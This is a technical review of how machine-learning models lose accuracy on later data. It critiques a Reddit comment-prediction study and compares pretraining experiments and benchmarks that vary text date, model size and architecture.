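The preprint does not define the figures after the ± signs. BERT's future R-squared on WallStreetBets is −2.044 ± 8.304. Because R-squared cannot exceed 1, scores with that average can have a standard error of at most 3.044, so 8.304 can't be a standard error. If it is a standard deviation, it must come from at least eight scores, which rules out the three or five repeated training runs that papers often report.

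The ± figures are most likely standard deviations across the future weeks. Cvejoski and colleagues also plot R-squared for each time step, and they give no ± figures for the training period, where repeated runs would also have produced a spread. A single week with an R-squared near −40, with the other weeks slightly below zero, would produce BERT's result. R-squared can fall that low in a week when all posts get similar numbers of comments, because its denominator is then very small. So −2.044 probably doesn't describe BERT's performance in a typical week.

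The training-period score seems to be a single R-squared over all test posts. If the future score is an average of weekly R-squared values, comparing the two could mislead. Suppose a forum has nine quiet weeks and one busy one, all with the same average number of comments per post. In each quiet week, the squared distances from that average add up to 1 and the model's squared errors add up to 2. In the busy week, the distances add up to 100 and the errors to 10. R-squared over all the posts together is 1 − 28/109, or 0.74, but the average of the ten weekly scores is −0.81. The model would seem to have become much worse, even though both scores come from the same predictions. This problem would affect the size of every model's decay in the study, but it matters less for comparisons between models on the same future weeks.

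Overlapping error bars don't rule out a real difference in those comparisons. On Politics, the dynamic model scored 0.408 ± 0.221 and RoBERTa 0.087 ± 0.352. If these are standard deviations over 20 weeks, the standard errors of the two averages are about 0.05 and 0.08, and the difference of 0.32 is about 3.5 times its own standard error. On WallStreetBets, the dynamic model's lead over the word-count network is 0.02 with a standard error of about 0.13, so the two are indistinguishable. The differences between the dynamic model and RoBERTa on AskScience and The Donald are also within the noise. This calculation treats the weeks as independent, which they may not be, and doesn't measure how much the scores would change after retraining each model from a different random start.

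### Signs of failed training runs

Several different models have identical future scores. On Politics, BERT with 50 static topics and RoBERTa with 25 static topics both scored −0.091 ± 0.047. On WallStreetBets, BERT with 25 static topics and the dynamic model with 25 topics both scored −0.016 ± 0.015. Different networks are very unlikely to match to three decimal places in both figures unless they all predicted the same constant for every post, as networks tend to do when training fails.

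RoBERTa with 25 static topics had learned nothing on Politics, since it scored −0.019 even on the training period. But BERT with 50 static topics scored 0.664 on the same period. Its predictions may have become constant on later posts, or its future score may come from a different training run that failed. Scores from different runs would also explain the opposite result on WallStreetBets, where the ζ-only baseline with 25 topics scored −0.004 on the training period and 0.510 on future posts. It is hard to see how a model that had learned nothing about the old posts could predict the new ones so well.

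RoBERTa's score of −0.002 ± 0.009 on WallStreetBets is suspicious for the same reason. It means RoBERTa predicted about as well as a constant in nearly every week. A simple network got 0.481 from the word counts of the same posts, so the connection between words and comments had evidently not disappeared. Repeating each run several times and scoring the same trained network on both periods would show whether these are cases of decay.

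### Which property made the difference

BERT and the dynamic model differ in size, pretraining and dynamics at once. The dynamic model also uses some pretraining, because its topic model and GRU both use GloVe, a set of word vectors learned from a large body of text. Cvejoski and colleagues also tuned the dynamic model more extensively, trying four combinations of settings for BERT and, for each number of topics, 16 for the dynamic model.

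The baselines with static topics allow cleaner comparisons, because replacing the GRU's static topics with dynamic ones changes little else. With the same number of topics, the dynamic version had the better future score in seven of twelve cases: all three on AskScience, two each on Politics and WallStreetBets, and none on The Donald. Some of the differences were very large. On Politics, the dynamic version scored 0.408 with 50 topics and the static one −0.017, but with 25 topics the dynamic version scored −0.016 and the static one 0.194. The variance of the noise in the state's movement was also set differently for each number of topics (0.2 for 25, 0.1 for 50 and 0.005 for 100), so it isn't clear which of the two caused these reversals.

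With static topics, replacing the GRU with BERT makes the text encoder both larger and pretrained. BERT scored better than the GRU in nine of twelve cases on the training period, but in only five of twelve on future posts. This is mild evidence that BERT's advantage does not last, though the comparison cannot separate the effect of size from that of pretraining, and failed runs may explain some of the results.

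Three comparisons are missing from the preprint. A GRU without topics would show how much the topics contribute. A small pretrained transformer would help separate the effect of pretraining from that of size. BERT with dynamic topics would show whether a large model also benefits from a state that changes over time. Cvejoski and colleagues argue that a low-capacity model should handle the changes over time, because each forum provides only one sequence of weeks (72 for WallStreetBets). Their argument fits the theory on complexity and drift, but it applies only to the part of the model that tracks the state. The part that processes the text learns from tens of thousands of posts and could still be large.

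The results for The Donald also weaken the proposed explanation. Cvejoski and colleagues found that the forum's topic proportions were mostly noise around a steady level, and they suggest that this left the dynamic model with nothing to exploit. But BERT's score fell from 0.667 to −0.047 on the same forum, and a change in topics cannot explain that drop if the topics hardly moved. The cause may have been concept drift or a change in the overall level of comments. The dynamic model is poorly suited to either, because the network that turns the summary into a prediction stays fixed after training.

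The most secure finding is therefore that, on Politics, a small model with a moving state predicted the next 20 weeks better than RoBERTa did, though the comparison probably used a single run of each. On WallStreetBets, the small model also beat both large models, but so did a network based on word counts.

No replication with language models from 2025 or 2026 appears to have been published. The nearest recent work is *Reddit-V* (2025), a dataset for predicting which Reddit posts go viral. It compares language models that were not trained on the task with fine-tuned models that can also process images. Meta's CodeLLaMA was the best of the models not trained on the task. Two fine-tuned models did better, OpenAI's CLIP by 3% and IDEFICS by 7%. This suggests that a general language model doesn't predict popularity well without examples from the forum, but *Reddit-V* does not measure how the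 advantage of fine-tuning changes as the examples age.

### Dynamics inside a pretrained model

Li and Flanigan (2024), in *Future Language Modeling from Temporal Document History*, combined a pretrained model, GPT-2, with dynamics on a different task: predicting the text of next year's research abstracts from those of earlier years. The abstracts come from the ACL Anthology, a collection of papers on language technology. They used 37,816 abstracts from 2003 to 2019 for training, 5,919 from 2020 for choosing settings, and 5,529 from 2021 for testing.

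A language model gives each possible next word a score and turns the scores into probabilities. Li and Flanigan add a bias B to each word's score, which depends on the year:

$$p(w) \propto \exp(\text{score}_w + B_{\text{year},\,w})$$

A bias of 0.7 roughly doubles a word's odds. In the simplest version, a small recurrent network computes the bias from the word's frequency in each of the previous few years. The word "pretrain", for example, became much more common in abstracts after 2018, so a network that continues the trend would give it a positive bias for the following year.

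A second version replaces the frequencies with a yearly average of the vectors that RoBERTa produces for the word in context. This version picked up fashionable terms but inserted them where they did not fit. For example, one generated abstract described a project on information extraction, then said that special attention would be given to summarising multiple documents. The third version adds a gate, which adjusts the strength of the bias according to the preceding words.

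The table gives perplexity on the 2021 abstracts, for all words and then only for content words, which exclude common words such as "the".

| Model | All words | Content words |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on all training years | 22.76 | 102.03 |
| GPT-2 fine-tuned on the three latest years | 21.06 | 92.06 |
| Bias from the previous year's frequency only | 21.23 | 88.38 |
| Bias from the trend in frequency | 20.20 | 87.68 |
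| Bias from vectors in context, no gate | 23.21 | 102.11 |
| Bias from vectors in context, with gate | 19.81 | 82.43 |

On the 2021 abstracts, the gated version's perplexity on content words was 19% lower than that of GPT-2 fine-tuned on all the years, and 10% lower than that of GPT-2 fine-tuned on the three latest. It also increased less between years, from 77.54 on the 2020 abstracts to 82.43 on those of 2021, while that of GPT-2 fine-tuned on all the years rose from 82.59 to 102.03. Discarding old data reduced GPT-2's gap with the gated version in 2021 by about half, as the theory of training windows would suggest.

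Some of the improvement probably comes from newer data. In Li and Flanigan's formula, the bias for 2021 uses information from 2020, a year that is not in the GPT-2 baseline's training set. Adding the previous year's frequencies, without a network to extrapolate them, lowered content perplexity from 102.03 to 88.38, and modelling the trend lowered it only a little further, to 87.68. The previous year's frequencies therefore account for almost all of the gain on content words, but modelling the trend provides about 40% of the gain on all words.

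Li and Flanigan also asked language researchers to rate generated abstracts without knowing which model had produced them. In 50% of the gated version's abstracts, the raters judged the proposed method to be new or in line with recent work, compared with 25% for GPT-2 fine-tuned on all the years. These ratings deserve less weight than the perplexities. The paper describes 100 abstracts per model, but every percentage for these two models is a rounded multiple of one twelfth, which is more likely with 12 abstracts than with 100. The reported averages over the six criteria, 63% and 46%, also don't match the individual scores, which average 67% and 40%.

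Predicting words is a different task from predicting comments, so this experiment does not fill the gap in the Reddit study. But it combined a small component that tracks change with a pretrained model that handles the text, and the combination beat the same pretrained model alone. Poor results from a static BERT are therefore weak evidence about what a large pretrained model could do with a representation of time.

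## Pretraining experiments that vary the date of the text and the size of the model

Researchers who pretrain their own language models can choose the dates of the text and keep everything else the same, which the Reddit study did not do. In all of these experiments, models predict text worse the further its date is from their training period, but the results differ on whether the decline is greater for larger models.

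### One model for each year of web text

In the newest of these experiments, Thomas and colleagues trained 35 models with 411 million parameters each. They trained each model on a single year of web pages from one of three corpora: FineWeb-Edu (2013 to 2025), DCLM-Baseline (2013 to 2022) and Nemotron-CC (2013 to 2024). All three are filtered versions of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The models share an architecture and settings, and each learned from 8.2 billion tokens (words or parts of words), or 20 per parameter.

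Write L(s,t) for the loss on text from year t of a model trained on year s. The loss is the logarithm of perplexity. The excess loss is

$$\Delta L(s,t) = L(s,t) - L(t,t)$$

A model can have a lower loss on newer text because that text is easier to predict, so an old model should be compared with a newly trained one on the same text. Suppose a model trained on text from 2015 has a loss of 3.20 on 2015 text and 3.15 on 2020 text. If a model trained on text from 2020 has a loss of 3.05 on the same 2020 text, the older model's excess loss is 0.10, so its perplexity is about 10.5% higher. The ratio that Iovine and colleagues propose also compares an old model with a newly trained one for this reason.

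In all three corpora, excess loss is smallest between neighbouring years and grows smoothly with the gap between the training and test years. It is larger when a model is trained on an earlier year and tested on a later one than the other way round, and a deployed model is always used on later text. Each year of each corpus had only one training run, but the same smooth pattern is unlikely to appear in all three corpora by chance.

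Part of this asymmetry may arise because web crawls include old pages that are still online. Training on a 2020 crawl therefore includes many pages written in 2015, but a 2015 crawl can't contain text from 2020. Test text from later crawls also includes old pages, so the excess loss probably understates how badly an old model predicts newly written pages.

Later crawls may also be better training material. In *Understanding Data Temporality Impact on Large Language Models Pre-training*, Fabre, Pilchen and colleagues (2026) took a model trained on pages from 2018 to 2021 and repeated the last stage of its training with pages from 2024. Its average score on general language tests rose from 71.7% to 73.2%. Excess loss corrects for differences in difficulty between test years, but not for differences in the quality of training data between years. If the crawls steadily improved, old models would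 look worse on text from later years and new models would look better on text from earlier ones.

### What changed in the web pages

Thomas and colleagues also measured how the corpora changed. The median document became longer, and the text became easier to compress. Almost every year, the mix of subjects, the mix of parts of speech and the average document vector moved further from their 2013 values. The researchers computed the average vector with several embedding models.

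They found that, over the years, the average vector of a single corpus moved about as far as DCLM-Baseline was from Nemotron-CC in 2013, and half as far as FineWeb-Edu was from DCLM-Baseline. A decade of change is therefore comparable to replacing one research group's filtered web corpus with another's.

Part of this comes from changes in how Common Crawl collects pages rather than in what people write. The sharpest yearly change in all three corpora came in 2017, when Common Crawl began to add pages within two links of the million most popular websites. The number of distinct websites doubled in FineWeb-Edu that year and tripled in the other two corpora. This shift adds to the excess loss of any model trained on text from before 2017 and tested on text from after it, but someone running a model on customer emails would not encounter it.

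Text written by AI is a more recent source of change. The share of AI text in FineWeb-Edu and Nemotron-CC, as estimated by a detector, was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and then rose sharply, as did the frequency of phrases typical of AI, such as "rich tapestry". Most of the other trends began years earlier, so AI text can't explain them, though it may have accelerated them. The corpora's quality filters don't seem to be the cause either, since the average quality scores in FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Baseline hardly changed.

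### An old model against an up-to-date one

In *Mind the Gap*, Lazaridou, Kuncoro and colleagues (2021) tested what happens when a model has many years of text and lacks only the latest, which the year-by-year models do not show. They trained a 287-million-parameter language model on text up to September 2017 and tested it on 24,000 documents from 2018 and 2019, a thousand for each month. A control model had the same architecture and amount of training text, but its text ran to the end of 2019 and left out some of the oldest documents.

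| Corpus | Training text | Share of control's text from 2018–2019 | Control's perplexity | Old model's perplexity | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMT news | 22.7 GB | 6.3% | 21.11 | 22.45 | 6.3% |
| CustomNews | 395.6 GB | 34.8% | 18.38 | 21.33 | 16.0% |
| arXiv abstracts | 0.7 GB | 14.5% | 21.38 | 23.07 | 7.9% |

The difference between the two models grew from month to month in every corpus. Its average size depends partly on how much of the control's training text came from the test period. In CustomNews, where the increase was largest, over a third did. The control could also learn from articles written after the ones in the test. A model in real use can't do that, so even constant retraining would probably recover less than the full 6% to 16%.

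The increase was fastest for proper nouns and numbers, and it was faster for articles on politics and sport than for those on lifestyle. Lazaridou and colleagues picked out 287 words that were frequent in the WMT test documents but absent or at least five times rarer in the training text. One was "Novichok", the nerve agent used in a 2018 poisoning in England. The old model's perplexity on the 287 words was 110, compared with 22 on all words.

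The effect of the training text's date depends on the task. Models whose training text ended earlier were substantially less accurate when answering questions from memory about who held a government post in 2019. But when models could read the relevant news article, an extra year of training text made no difference. On 10,000 questions about articles from 2009, a model trained on text up to the end of 2008 and one trained on text up to the end of 2009 both scored 0.47 on F1, a measure of overlap with the correct answer.

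### 287 million against 448 million parameters

Lazaridou and colleagues then trained a larger model, with 448 million parameters, on the old text. Its perplexity was 5.5% lower than the smaller old model's, but it became outdated at about the same rate. They fitted a line to each model's monthly increase in perplexity over the control and found no significant difference between the slopes. Updating the model as new articles arrived slowed the decay.

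They compared both old models with the same 287-million-parameter control because they did not train a larger model on recent text. The comparison therefore can't show how much the larger model lost by being old. Suppose the small control has a perplexity of 20, the small old model 22 and the large old model 20.8. The reported increases would be 10% and 4%, however well a large model trained on recent text would have done. If that model would have reached 19.2, being old raises the large model's perplexity by 8%, less than the 10% for the small one. If it would have reached 18.5, the increase is 12%, more than for the small one.

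The missing control affects the slopes less. The existing control was trained on the same number of documents from every test month, so a larger version would probably improve on it by a similar percentage in each month. The finding about the rate of decay is therefore fairly safe for these two model sizes. It also fits the sketch from learning theory, in which a complex model starts out worse on changing data but does not decay faster afterwards.

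The experiment can be used to compare size directly with recency. If the 5.5% improvement applies to the WMT corpus, the large old model's perplexity there averages about 21.2 over the two years, almost equal to the small control's 21.11. In that case, making the model 56% larger roughly compensated for text that was up to two years out of date. It did not compensate in CustomNews, where the same improvement gives a perplexity of about 20.2, well above the control's 18.38. By late 2019 the small control had lower perplexity in both corpora.

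### Old text and old labels

A classifier built on a language model can be out of date because its pretraining text or its labelled examples are old. Luu, Khashabi and colleagues (2021), in *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment*, compared these two causes on eight tasks, mainly with GPT-2. They kept the test period fixed and fine-tuned the model on about the same number of examples from each training period.

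They summarise the result as a slope, the number of points lost per year between the training and test data. Suppose that models fine-tuned on examples from 2019, 2018 and 2017 score 80, 74 and 68 on tweets from 2019. The slope is then 6 points per year. The fit also includes models trained on data from after the test period, so the slope averages losses on later data with losses on earlier data. If models lose more on later data, as in the year-by-year experiment, the slope understates how quickly a model gets worse in use, where it is applied only to later data.

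Over five years, the F1 score (here on a scale from 0 to 100) fell by as much as 40 points for guessing an American politician's party from a tweet, but by only about 1 point for guessing the star rating of a restaurant review. Some of the fall in the party task coincided with label shift. In 2015 the dataset had more than twice as many Republican tweets as Democratic ones, and by 2020 the proportions had reversed.

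Luu and colleagues also continued GPT-2's pretraining on unlabelled text from the test period before fine-tuning it. This helped only a little compared with training on labelled examples from that period. Unlabelled tweets don't show how the connection between words and political parties has changed.

A single slope is a fair summary only if performance falls by about the same amount each year. Nylund, Gururangan and Smith (2024), in *Time is Encoded in the Weights of Finetuned Language Models*, found that the performance of Google's T5 language models of different sizes fell almost linearly as the number of years between the training and test text increased.

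### 20 million against 1.5 billion parameters

In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) used the same kind of slope to measure the effect of the pretraining text's age. They pretrained models of 20 million and 1.5 billion parameters on four versions of C4, a filtered web corpus, with cutoffs in 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from every available period of five of Luu and colleagues' tasks, and tested it on every period.

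The table gives the average loss, in points, for each year between the training data and the test.

| Task | Old labels, 20M | Old labels, 1.5B | Old pretraining text, 20M | Old pretraining text, 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher of a news article | 5.82 | 5.63 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| News summaries | 0.80 | 2.91 | −0.31 | 0.73 |
| Party of a politician's tweet | 3.74 | 4.93 | 0.50 | 0.28 |
| Type of name in a tweet | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.23 |
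| Conference of an AI paper | 0.94 | 0.24 | 0.11 | 0.23 |
| Average | 2.36 | 2.84 | 0.08 | 0.41 |

For the larger model, performance fell about seven times as fast with the age of the labels as with the age of the pretraining text. At these rates, three-year-old labels lower performance by 8.5 points, and pretraining text of the same age lowers it by 1.2. The smaller loss is still important because fine-tuning on current labels did not fully make up for an old language model. The slope for pretraining includes models fine-tuned on labels from the test period, and in the larger model it was significantly above zero on all five tasks.

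As in the year-by-year experiment, performance fell more steeply when the test data came after the pretraining text than when it came before. Still, models pretrained on text up to 2022 did worse on test data from the Obama years than models pretrained on older text.

The difference between sizes is less certain than the averages of 0.08 and 0.41 suggest. Summarisation accounts for about three-fifths of it, and on the party task the small model lost more than the large one. Across the five tasks, the average difference is about 1.6 times its standard error, so it could be due to chance. Longpre and colleagues also could do only one pretraining run for each cutoff because of the cost. Still, the age of the text predicted performance much better for the larger models (average correlation 0.61) than for the small ones (0.07).

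Results for the same task also vary between studies. In Luu and colleagues' experiments with GPT-2, performance on the party task fell by 7.72 points for each year the labels aged, compared with 3.74 and 4.93 points for the two model sizes in the table. This difference between studies is much larger than the difference between the two sizes.

### Newer experiments with larger models

By 2026, Fabre and colleagues had trained two 6-billion-parameter models on 2.5 trillion tokens each. They trained one on web pages from 2018 to 2025 in chronological order and the other on pages from 2020 to 2024 in random order, as is standard.

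They tested both on more than 7,000 questions whose answers had changed at least twice since 2018. For example, the coach of the Charlotte Hornets, a basketball team, was James Borrego in 2019 and Charles Lee in 2024. The wrong options are mostly people who were the right answer in a neighbouring year, so general knowledge of the subject isn't enough.

The model with shuffled pages did best on questions about 2015 and 2020. On questions about 2024, it performed close to chance, even though its training data included pages from that year. Versions saved earlier in training had the same pattern, so training on more tokens did not fix it. Fabre and colleagues suggest that older facts dominate because successive crawls repeat them. The training cutoff can therefore make a model look more up to date than it is, and some of the apparent decay after the cutoff may already be present before it.

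The chronological model had the opposite pattern. Its final version answered 34.1% of questions about 2018 correctly, 32.4% for 2020, 35.2% for 2022 and 38.6% for 2024, where guessing would get about 25%. It also matched the shuffled model on general language tests by the end of training, after trailing for much of it. The comparison for 2024 is not quite fair, because only the chronological model saw pages from 2025, many of which would mention events of the year before. But the order of the text clearly made a difference, since earlier versions of the chronological model, saved after each year of pages, were also most accurate on the year just before their data ended.

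Both models have the same number of parameters, so the experiment does not test the effect of size. However, Fabre and colleagues also asked published models of different sizes the same questions. Within a family, the larger models were more accurate for every year, but their accuracy declined towards recent years in the same way as that of the smaller models. Lazaridou and colleagues had found the same pattern with much smaller models.

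In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained models with 1.5 billion and 4 billion parameters, with a version of each for the end of every year from 2013 to 2024. They built the models to test investment strategies without using information from the future, and did not measure decay. In one test, they used the 4-billion-parameter versions to turn company news into signals for buying shares, always using the version from the end of the previous year. The resulting portfolios did about as well as those built with the final version, which was trained on text from the whole period and beyond. More recent pretraining text therefore seems to have helped little for this use.

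### Why the results on size differ

Longpre and colleagues found that larger models decay more, using models from 20 million to 1.5 billion parameters, a range of just over six doublings. Lazaridou and colleagues found that size has no effect on decay, but their models ranged only from 287 million to 448 million parameters, about two-thirds of one doubling. If every doubling added the same amount to yearly decay, the narrower range would contain only a tenth of the effect in the wider one, which a test on 24 monthly values could easily miss.

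The studies also measure losses differently: Lazaridou and colleagues report percentage changes in perplexity, while Longpre and colleagues report points on task scores. Suppose a small model's accuracy falls from 60% to 57% and a large one's from 80% to 76%. The large model lost more points, but both lost 5% of their score. With perplexity, the large model looks better in absolute terms. If perplexity rises from 40 to 44 in the small model and from 20 to 22 in the large one, both increases are 10%, but the large model's is half as big in absolute terms. The choice of measure can't fully explain the results, because for losses of 0.08 and 0.41 points to be the same percentage, the larger model's scores would have to be about five times as high as the small one's.

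Longpre and colleagues raise another possibility, that the small models never learned the details that go out of date. Suppose a test has 100 questions, 20 of which depend on current facts. A small model answers 48 of the other 80 correctly and none of the 20, so it scores 48 both now and three years later. A large model answers 64 of the 80 and 12 of the 20, for a score of 76. Three years later, only 2 of its 12 answers about current facts are still right, and it scores 66. The large model has lost 10 points but is still 18 points ahead. Greater decay can be a side effect of knowing more, so it isn't by itself a reason to choose a small model.

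Some of the newer results fit this explanation. On an older set of questions about changing facts, the models that Fabre and colleagues tested mostly scored between 1.5% and 10%, too low to show much decay. On the researchers' own questions, the chronological model had an F1 score of about 0.4 for the most popular tenth of subjects but only 0.10 to 0.15 for the less popular half. Even a model with 6 billion parameters mainly learns the current facts that its training text repeats often.

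Su, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves During Pretraining?*, found that models learn some date-dependent material late in training. They used eight yearly versions of Kelly and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter model to score 16,239 ordinary test questions by how much the probability of the question and its answer varied from one version to the next. They then tested six other models throughout training. Early on, the models did about equally well on questions with stable and variable probabilities. By the end, they did better on the variable ones in 34 of 36 comparisons, by 7.3 points on average. Adjusting for question difficulty reduced the difference to 3.7 points, and further adjustments reduced it to 1.4. If small models stop improving before this late stage, they would have learned less material that can go out of date.

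That step is an inference, because Su and colleagues studied the length of training, not decay. Kelly and colleagues also describe the yearly models as successive stages of training on text in date order, so the later versions have seen more text as well as newer text. Their score may therefore count a question as variable just because models keep getting better at it with more training, and other models would naturally improve on such questions late in training too. Many of the variable questions are also about things that don't change, such as how to tell when baked goods are done.

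Other evidence limits this explanation. The 20-million-parameter models lost 2.36 points a year from old labels, nearly as much as the larger models' 2.84, so they can learn patterns that go out of date. Small models also lose accuracy with age when the task is to predict words, as happened with the 45-million-parameter models that Valavi and colleagues trained on Reddit text and the 411-million-parameter models trained on single years. The smallest models seem not to carry dated knowledge from pretraining into a different task.

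A direct test would train models of several sizes on each year's text and compute each model's excess loss against a control of the same size. None of these experiments did that. Kelly and colleagues' yearly models come closest, but the smaller ones were trained on 170 billion tokens (about 113 per parameter) and the larger ones on a trillion (about 250 per parameter), so a difference in decay between them could come from either the amount of training or the size.

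## Benchmarks that compare architectures on later images, text and network traffic

Each pretraining experiment studied one kind of language model. Benchmarks built from dated examples also cover images, hospital records and network traffic, and some test many architectures on the same data. Later benchmarks followed the approach of Wild-Time, which Yao and colleagues released in 2022.

### Wild-Time

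Wild-Time has six tasks but only five datasets, because two of the tasks use the same hospital records. Yao and colleagues trained networks on the earlier years of each dataset and tested them on the later years. They compared ordinary training with 12 other methods, most of them designed to help a model handle changing data. The table gives the scores for ordinary training, then the best score that any of the 13 methods reached on the later years.

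| Task | In-distribution | Future | Best future score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex of a student, from a yearbook portrait | 98.0 | 79.5 | 84.3 |
| Land use, from a satellite image | 58.1 | 54.1 | 54.1 |
| Return to hospital within 15 days | 73.0 | 61.3 | 66.4 |
| Death in hospital | 90.9 | 72.9 | 78.0 |
| Section of a news site, from a headline | 79.4 | 70.4 | 71.2 |
| Subject of a research paper, from its title | 53.8 | 45.9 | 50.4 |

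The scores are accuracies, except the one for predicting deaths in hospital, which is an AUC. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who died had a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient who survived. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%.

The abstract gives an average drop of 20%, but the drops in the table average 11.5 points, or 15% of the in-distribution score. Yao and colleagues accepted only datasets on which performance fell substantially and gradually, so neither figure estimates what a typical model would lose.

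The portraits come from 128 American high schools. The benchmark shrinks them to 32 by 32 greyscale pixels and uses those from 1930 to 1970 for training and those from 1971 to 2013 for testing. Accuracy was 63% in the worst test year, but it did not fall steadily over time. Models did better on portraits from 1991 to 1996 than on those from 1981 to 1986, so the drop in accuracy doesn't depend only on the number of years since training.

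The research papers come from arXiv, a website where scientists post their work. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified each paper into one of 172 subjects from its title alone. It was trained on papers from 2007 to 2016 and tested on papers from 2017 to 2022. Training on the years in order, instead of mixing them, raised the score on later papers from 45.9% to 50.3%, which closed more than half of the gap between scores on earlier and later papers. Training in order gives the most recent titles the most influence on the final weights, much as a shorter training window would. The benchmark dates papers by their latest update, so some of the "later" titles are old, and the drop in score probably understates the real change.

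No method was reliable across tasks, so choosing one in advance could easily have made results worse than ordinary training. Elastic weight consolidation, which trains on the periods in order and discourages changes to weights that mattered for earlier periods, was the best method for research papers and hospital readmissions. But it scored 44.0% on satellite images and 62.1% on deaths, about 10 points below ordinary training on both.

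On each dataset, Wild-Time compares training methods using the same network, so it can't show whether large or small models lose less performance on later data.

### Portraits and the drift matrix

In July 2026, Holzinger and Colletti published a study that varies the network instead. For each network, they fill in a drift matrix, the grid of training cutoffs and test periods described earlier. The model in the row for 1944, for example, trains on portraits from every year up to 1944. A network's in-distribution score is the average of the diagonal, where the test year is the cutoff year, and its future score is the average of the cells to the right of the diagonal. They do not update any model after its cutoff, so the study does not cover retraining policies.

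Twelve of the 21 models are networks trained from scratch on the portraits, with 75,000 to 2.2 million parameters. Plain networks treat the image as a list of pixels, while convolutional networks detect small patterns anywhere in it. Residual networks are convolutional networks with shortcuts between layers, and vision transformers divide the image into patches and learn how to combine them. The other nine models are frozen encoders, such as CLIP, with 22 to 93 million parameters. The table shows seven of the models, and its last column is a recalculation explained below.

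| Model | In-distribution | Future | Decay | Share of advantage over chance lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large convolutional network | 92.7 | 79.0 | 13.7 | 32% |
| Large residual network | 90.0 | 76.1 | 13.9 | 35% |
| Medium plain network | 85.7 | 73.0 | 12.7 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen | 79.8 | 70.6 | 9.2 | 31% |
| CLIP, frozen | 73.2 | 64.1 | 9.1 | 39% |
| Small plain network | 69.4 | 62.3 | 7.1 | 37% |
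| DINOv3, frozen | 65.8 | 57.9 | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti conclude that the most accurate networks are the least robust. They argue that convolutional networks pick up sharp local details, which distinguish the sexes well within a period but become less useful as hair, clothes and image quality change. Maps of the pixels that most affect the predictions fit this explanation. For a convolutional network trained on pictures up to 1970, these pixels are concentrated around the eyes, while for a plain network they are spread over the whole picture, including the background.

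But the convolutional networks are still the most accurate on later portraits. Decay in points also favours models that had little accuracy to lose. A coin toss scores 50% in every year, so it has no decay at all. A fairer measure divides the decay by the model's original advantage over guessing:

$$\text{share lost} = \frac{\text{decay}}{\text{in-distribution score} - 50}$$

By this measure, the large convolutional network loses 32% (13.7/42.7) and the small plain network loses 37% (7.1/19.4), which reverses their order. The frozen encoders lose between 31% and 50%, and DINOv3, which the paper describes as the steadiest of them, loses the most.

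The explanation based on local details also doesn't fit the results for the medium and large plain networks. They have no built-in preference for local patterns, yet they lost 12.7 and 12.2 points, about the same as the smallest convolutional network (12.3). The small plain network probably looks stable because it learned so little. Within the convolutional and residual families, larger versions lost slightly more but also scored higher on future data.

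The two averages also give different weights to the training cutoffs. Suppose there are only three periods and the data don't change over time, but a network improves with more training data, scoring 60% on every period after training on one, 80% after two and 90% after three. The diagonal cells average 76.7%. The future cells average 66.7%, because the earliest model contributes two scores of 60% and the next contributes one of 80%. The network would appear to decay by 10 percentage points without any temporal shift, while a network that scored 65% regardless of how much data it had would show no decay.

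The first half of the 104 yearly cutoffs supplies three-quarters of the future cells but only half of the diagonal. This extra weight on early cutoffs inflates the large convolutional network's decay more than the small plain network's, because the large network's average on later years rises from 45% with the 1905 cutoff to 91% with the 1978 cutoff, while the small network's rises only from 46% to 69%.

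Comparing models at a single cutoff avoids this problem. These are the family averages for 1944:

| Family | In-distribution | Future | Decay | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 97.0 | 80.3 | 16.7 | 36% |
| Residual | 98.2 | 82.0 | 16.2 | 34% |
| Plain | 82.4 | 70.0 | 12.4 | 38% |
| Vision transformer | 91.0 | 70.7 | 20.3 | 50% |
| Frozen encoder | 88.6 | 67.2 | 21.4 | 55% |

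Here the frozen encoders lose the most, even when the loss is measured in points. With a 1978 cutoff, every family does better on later portraits than on those from 1978, by between 1.4 and 5.9 points. Portraits from the late 1970s were apparently harder, perhaps because of the hairstyles. The same happens with a 2012 cutoff, but that result means little because there is only one later year and the 2012 test set probably has only 38 portraits. The 2012 scores are all multiples of 1/190, as they would be if averaged over five training runs on a test set of that size.

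Holzinger and Colletti also plot accuracy against the gap in years, and at the largest gaps every model's accuracy is close to chance. But only models trained on the first few years can be tested a century later, and those years have so few portraits that the models would do poorly in any period.

### Reviews and abstracts

The small text networks in the same study all take token vectors from a frozen RoBERTa as input, so they differ only in what comes after the encoder. Other models in the study add only an output layer to a frozen encoder.

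One task is to predict the star rating of an Amazon review from its text, using a sample of 300,000 reviews from 2014 to 2023. The measure is the mean squared error for each rating, averaged over the five ratings so that the many five-star reviews don't dominate. Predicting three stars every time would give an error of (4 + 1 + 0 + 1 + 4)/5 = 2.

| Model | In-distribution error | Future error | Decay |
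|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer on RoBERTa's token vectors | 0.686 | 0.776 | 0.090 |
| Small GRU on RoBERTa's token vectors | 0.681 | 0.797 | 0.116 |
| Small network on the average token vector | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| DeBERTa-v3 with an output layer | 0.806 | 0.849 | 0.043 |
| RoBERTa with an output layer | 0.856 | 0.944 | 0.088 |

On this task, the claim about accuracy and robustness still holds after correcting for the starting point. A constant guess has an error of 2. The GRU loses 9% of its advantage over that guess, the network that averages the vectors loses 6%, and DeBERTa loses 4%. The GRU still has the second-lowest future error of the 19 models, while DeBERTa ranks tenth.

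According to Holzinger and Colletti, networks that average the vectors overtake recurrent networks far enough into the future. This happens when the models are trained only on the first half of 2014, with an average future error of 1.10 for the recurrent networks and 0.99 for the averaging networks. With cutoffs in early 2017, 2020 and 2023, the recurrent networks do better on later reviews. At the 2020 cutoff, their error is 0.72, compared with 0.80 for the averaging networks. The reversal therefore seems to depend on having very little training data.

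A cleaner comparison is between the small transformer and RoBERTa with an output layer, because both keep the same pretrained weights fixed. The small transformer adds about 83,000 trainable parameters, compared with 769 in the output layer. Its error is much lower in both periods, and the two models' decay is almost identical, so learning more from the labels did not make the small transformer less stable.

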